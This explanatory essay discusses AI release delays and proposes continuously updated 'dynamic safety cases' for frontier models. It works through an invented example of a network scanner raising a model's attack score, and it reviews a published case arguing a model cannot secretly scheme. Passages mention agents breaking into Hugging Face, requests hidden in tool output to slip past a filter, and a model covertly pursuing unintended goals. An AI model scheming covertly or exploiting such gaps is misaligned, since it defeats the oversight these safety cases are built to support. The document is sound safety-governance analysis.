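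At the end of November Amodei called for a law to make some of this compulsory, including a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Anthropic also took two steps voluntarily. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable ones, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

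The second step addresses a weakness in testing before release. A company can hold a model back from the public for 30 days while its own researchers use it to build the next one. That would delay release without slowing development, and reviewers would face an even bigger jump in capability next time. Fourteen days is short for a serious evaluation, but it puts the delay in the right place, before the company's own researchers start using the model.

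In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei on several points of law but doubts his overall strategy. Amodei hopes that a leading company with good practices will push others to copy them. Mowshowitz replies that staying in the lead also pushes others to go faster, and he considers even the best current practices woefully inadequate.

### The cost to competition

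The most common objection to slowing down is that competitors, especially in China, would not. RANE, a risk analysis firm, warned in June that limits on releasing and exporting models could slow American innovation and let Chinese companies win. Amodei rejects a complete stop partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. But he and Mowshowitz think the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways, such as by controlling chip exports.

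Some kinds of slowdown reduce a country's lead more than others. A 30-day review delays the first model by up to 30 days, but the developer can work on the next one in the meantime. Later models can then appear as often as before, each about a month later than it would have without the review. The country therefore loses about a month of its lead in total, no matter how many models are released.

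American companies would lose more of their lead the longer a limit on growth lasted. Suppose they are six months ahead and agree to let time horizons double only every six months, while Chinese companies keep doubling theirs every 3.6 months. The lead would be gone in 15 months. This assumes that the Chinese companies could keep up their pace without new American models to learn from, which may be wrong. But the example shows why Amodei combines slower development with export controls and talks with China, and why the competition objection is much stronger against a growth limit than against a month of testing.

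### Fixes that have to wait

Delay can also make people less safe. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues point out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that companies that build on frontier models may have to wait for new capabilities. Some of those capabilities are defensive. A bank, for example, might want a new model to find the flaws in its software before criminals do. When Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 in June, any organisation using it for that purpose lost access to it.

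Early access for trusted partners helps somewhat, because the government and the developer can choose hospitals, banks and power companies to get the model first. It helps small organisations less, because they are unlikely to be chosen.

Companies should not have to wait 30 days to make a safety improvement, such as repairing a filter, to a model that is already on sale. The government could let them change safeguards immediately and notify it the same day, as long as the underlying model, its tools and its access stayed the same.

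The harder case is a new model that is both safer and more capable. A developer might say that its new model resists manipulation far better than the old one, so every day of review leaves the public with the worse product. That could be true, but the new model could also be much better at hacking. The developer should first try to add the improved safeguards to the old model. If the safeguards can't be separated from the new model, reviewers would have to compare the danger of waiting with the danger of release, and could reasonably test that model ahead of others in the queue.

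## Dynamic safety cases: a proposal for continuously updated plans

Government testers examine a model before release, but their findings can soon go out of date, for example if the developer connects the model to a new tool. A dynamic safety case is a proposed safety plan that would detect such changes automatically. The developer would link each claim in the plan to a measurement, and the claim would no longer count as true once the measurement crossed a limit.

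### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument in which a developer or operator uses evidence to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The Seveso safety report is similar, since chemical operators must also show that their safety measures are good enough.

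Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed that AI developers write them too. They divide a case into four parts and illustrate each with a sketch for a model that anyone can use online:

| Part | What the developer states | Example from the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system, its users and the conditions under which the case holds | Anyone with a free account can use the model |
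| Objective | What "safe enough" means | Less than a one-in-10-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people |
| Argument | Why the evidence shows that the system meets the objective | The model is not capable enough to cause serious harm, even if it tries |
| Evidence | Test results, expert judgements and other facts | A report by outside testers |

A safety case covers only one system, unlike a frontier safety framework. The safety case must also justify the framework. For example, a developer that says its model is below a capability threshold must explain why models below that threshold are safe enough.

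Buhl and colleagues wanted developers to keep updating the safety case after release, at regular intervals and after events such as a new jailbreak. In the same year, Cârlan and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), their system would link claims to live measurements and revise the case semi-automatically. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated it on an argument about hacking.

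### From a claim to an automatic check

The developer breaks its main claim, that the system is safe enough, into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. It then chooses an indicator and a limit for each important claim. If the indicator crosses the limit, software marks the claim as failed, along with every larger claim that depends on it. A rule then determines who must act and how soon.

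The idea of indicators with limits comes from UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that the standard requires companies to use "leading" indicators, which give warning before anyone gets hurt, and not only "lagging" ones, such as accidents. A fail-safe that activates unexpectedly is a leading indicator. When an indicator crosses its limit, the company can restrict how people use the product, repair it or revise the safety case.

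### An example: a new tool raises the score

Suppose a developer sells a model that helps companies manage their computer networks. One claim in its safety case is that the model gives a novice little help with attacking a water company. The figures in this example are invented.

The evidence is a test of 200 attack tasks. In an earlier trial, novices who used a model that solved 25 per cent of the tasks did no better than novices with a search engine, so the developer sets the limit at 25 per cent. To allow for chance, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's score must be below this limit. A second indicator, with a limit of zero, counts the tools that customers use with the model but that the test did not include.

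On 3 March another company publishes a network scanner that plugs into the model. The second indicator rises from zero to one overnight, and the software reruns the attack test with the scanner.

| Date | Set-up | Tasks solved | Upper end of interval | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | No scanner | 36 (18%) | 24% | Yes |
| 4 March | Scanner added | 62 (31%) | 38% | No |
| 10 March | Scanner works only on networks the customer has proved it owns | 41 (20.5%) | 27% | No |
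| 17 March | As above, and a person must confirm each scan | 35 (17.5%) | 23% | Yes |

On 4 March the claim fails. The main claim depends on it, so approval for deployment lapses as well. Under the developer's rule, the head of security must block the scanner within four hours, and the regulator must be sent a report the same day. The product team cannot overrule this. Without the scanner, the model is back in the set-up that passed in February, so customers can keep using it while engineers work on a fix.

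The first repair brings the score down to 20.5 per cent, but the true figure could still be above 25 per cent. The second repair passes, and the scanner regains approval on 17 March. If the regulator had agreed to these restrictions in advance, as the FDA can for planned changes to medical devices, the developer would not have needed separate consent for the repair.

The developer could also pass by luck if it kept retesting. If a set-up's true success rate were exactly 25 per cent, one test would wrongly clear it about 2 per cent of the time. In 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one pass would be about a third. The safety case should therefore limit the number of retests or require the developer to pool the results.

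### Who acts, and how quickly

The software could also enforce the rule itself. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* describes a prototype that stores each safety claim as a machine-readable record, tied to the exact version of the model or dataset tested. An automatic gate blocks the release if the records do not satisfy the safety policy. *ACCESS* (2024), a method for building safety cases for robots and other autonomous systems, instead uses automatic evaluation to report whether the case is still valid, but never to take control of the system.

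Automatic blocking suits new releases because it leaves everything as it was, so a false alarm only causes a delay. Shutting down a model that hospitals already depend on could itself hurt people, so it makes sense for a person to decide. But the rule should also cover what happens if that person does not respond in time.

The right deadline depends on how quickly harm could follow. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that pays testers to keep looking for ways around its safeguards after release, including by buying these methods on black markets. The developer estimates the risk of misuse from how much effort the testers need. If it forecasts that the risk will cross a limit, it has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

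Clymer and colleagues tested that deadline in a simulation in which the safeguards suddenly stopped working completely. The risk took three months to cross the limit, so responding within one month was soon enough. But the numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that an attacker needs at least two weeks. They leave faster threats as an open question. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so within about a week, so a one-month deadline would have been too slow.

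### What developers and researchers have tried

No frontier AI company had published a safety case when *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* came out in January 2025. Later that year, Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

Six outside reviewers examined that case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues. They praised its clear structure but said it should have explained what behaviour would make it invalid. Software cannot check a case that lacks such conditions. The reviewers also could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

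Researchers have tried automatic updating on a much simpler problem, recognising traffic cones. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, used a driving simulator to test a claim about a cone detector. Before the drive, the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106. If *r* is the number of successes and *s* the number of failures, their method gives

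belief = r / (r + s + 2)

or about 95.6 per cent. Disbelief is s / (r + s + 2), about 4.3 per cent, and the remaining 0.1 per cent is uncertainty, which shrinks as evidence accumulates.

One more missed cone would lower the belief by only 0.04 percentage points, so a long good record could hide a new fault. Herd and colleagues therefore raise confidence gradually during the drive while the detector stays within its limit, but lower it at once when the detector misses too many nearby cones. This is a sensible choice for a safety alarm, but the result is no longer an ordinary estimate of how often the detector works.

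No frontier developer appears to have published a safety case that updates itself. A cone detector is also a much easier subject for one than a general-purpose model, because a simulator records where every cone is, while nobody has a complete list of what a general-purpose model can do.

### The assumption nobody wrote down

Automatic checks can show that a stated assumption has stopped being true, but they cannot find one that nobody stated. In the scanner example, the system worked because someone had thought to count untested tools. Suppose customers instead run ten copies of the model, which share notes and together solve 90 of the 200 tasks. The official test uses one copy and no new tool has appeared, so both indicators stay within their limits even though the claim is now false.

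Ratiu and colleagues recognise this weakness and, as a partial remedy, suggest a second set of indicators to monitor the first. One of these would raise an alarm if an accident happened when no other indicator had crossed its limit. The alarm would show that the safety case was incomplete, but only after the accident.

The Google DeepMind case had a similar problem, according to its reviewers. It assumed that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it was as good at acting covertly as the most skilled humans. The reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone hiding anything. The outage shows that a single change by someone with trusted access can be enough to cause severe harm, though it does not prove that a model could do the same on purpose without getting caught. Testing the model's stealth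 every day would not have exposed this gap, because the doubtful step was the assumption that severe harm requires that much stealth.

Feakins and colleagues argue more broadly that safety cases for frontier AI concentrate on the moment of deployment and on tests that failed to find a problem. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout their design, and testing is only part of the argument for their safety. More frequent tests would give a developer newer test results, but not the missing evidence about how it built the model.

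The best reply is a periodic review of the whole case by people who do not start from the developer's list of hazards. The reviewers of the Google DeepMind case recommend that outsiders make their own list of ways a system could cause harm before comparing it with the developer's. Each reviewer should do this alone before the group meets. At Buncefield, someone who worked this way might have asked about a vapour cloud before seeing the calculations for a pool fire.

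In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the developer must write a new safety case once the model has improved by more than a set margin, such as a year's expected gains from better tools and prompts.

### More updates than anyone can read

The six reviewers of the Google DeepMind case each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or four person-months in all, to produce one round of comments on one kind of risk. At that depth, a regulator would need eight full-time staff to review about 24 frontier releases a year. But if five companies each updated a case every week, and the regulator reviewed the whole case each time, it would need 87.

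Reviewing only the changes would reduce the work. If each weekly update changed 5 per cent of the case, four or five people could read the changes, in addition to the eight doing full reviews. France's short review notice for chemical sites saves work in a similar way. For software, *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes ReASSURE, a method that identifies which parts of a safety case an update affects and helps engineers decide which evidence to replace first.

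This works only if the developer has recorded which claims depend on which facts. In the scanner example, an attacker might hide a dangerous request in the scan results, which the model's filter does not check. If the developer had not recorded that the filter's effectiveness depends on the model's tools, the software would not mark the claim about the filter for review. Full reviews therefore need to check the links between claims as well as the claims themselves.

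A safety case that updates itself could also become one that nobody understands. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and another group of colleagues warn that fast releases and AI-written documents are making a safety case weaker evidence that the people in charge understand the risks. They propose that each decision-maker show they can explain the case, reason from it, predict the effects of changes, challenge it and revise it. The head of security in the example might have to say which claims would fail if the scanner could run overnight without supervision. The group has designed such tests but has not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

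### Who chooses the indicators

A developer that chooses its own indicators can pick ones that rarely move. In the example, it could have counted customer complaints about attacks instead of running the attack test. It could also have raised the limit from 25 to 40 per cent on 4 March, and the claim would have held again without any repair. This worry is realistic because AI companies already rewrite their frameworks shortly before launches.

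Companies can also be vague about when they will update a safety case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's statement that it may update its safety cases "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The assessors welcomed the monitoring but wanted to know what would make an update necessary.

A regulator could require approval for any change to an indicator or its limit, while letting the developer update the measurements freely. It could also add its own indicators. For instance, an outside laboratory could run a secret set of 200 attack tasks each month. If the laboratory's score were much higher than the developer's, the regulator would have reason to order a full review, even if every indicator in the safety case was within its limit.

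A developer that cannot see the tasks in a secret test cannot easily show that they are faulty. An independent expert with access to both sets of tasks could settle such disputes. While a dispute is open, the developer could keep selling the latest version that passed both tests, so it would not have to withdraw the whole product over a disagreement about scoring.
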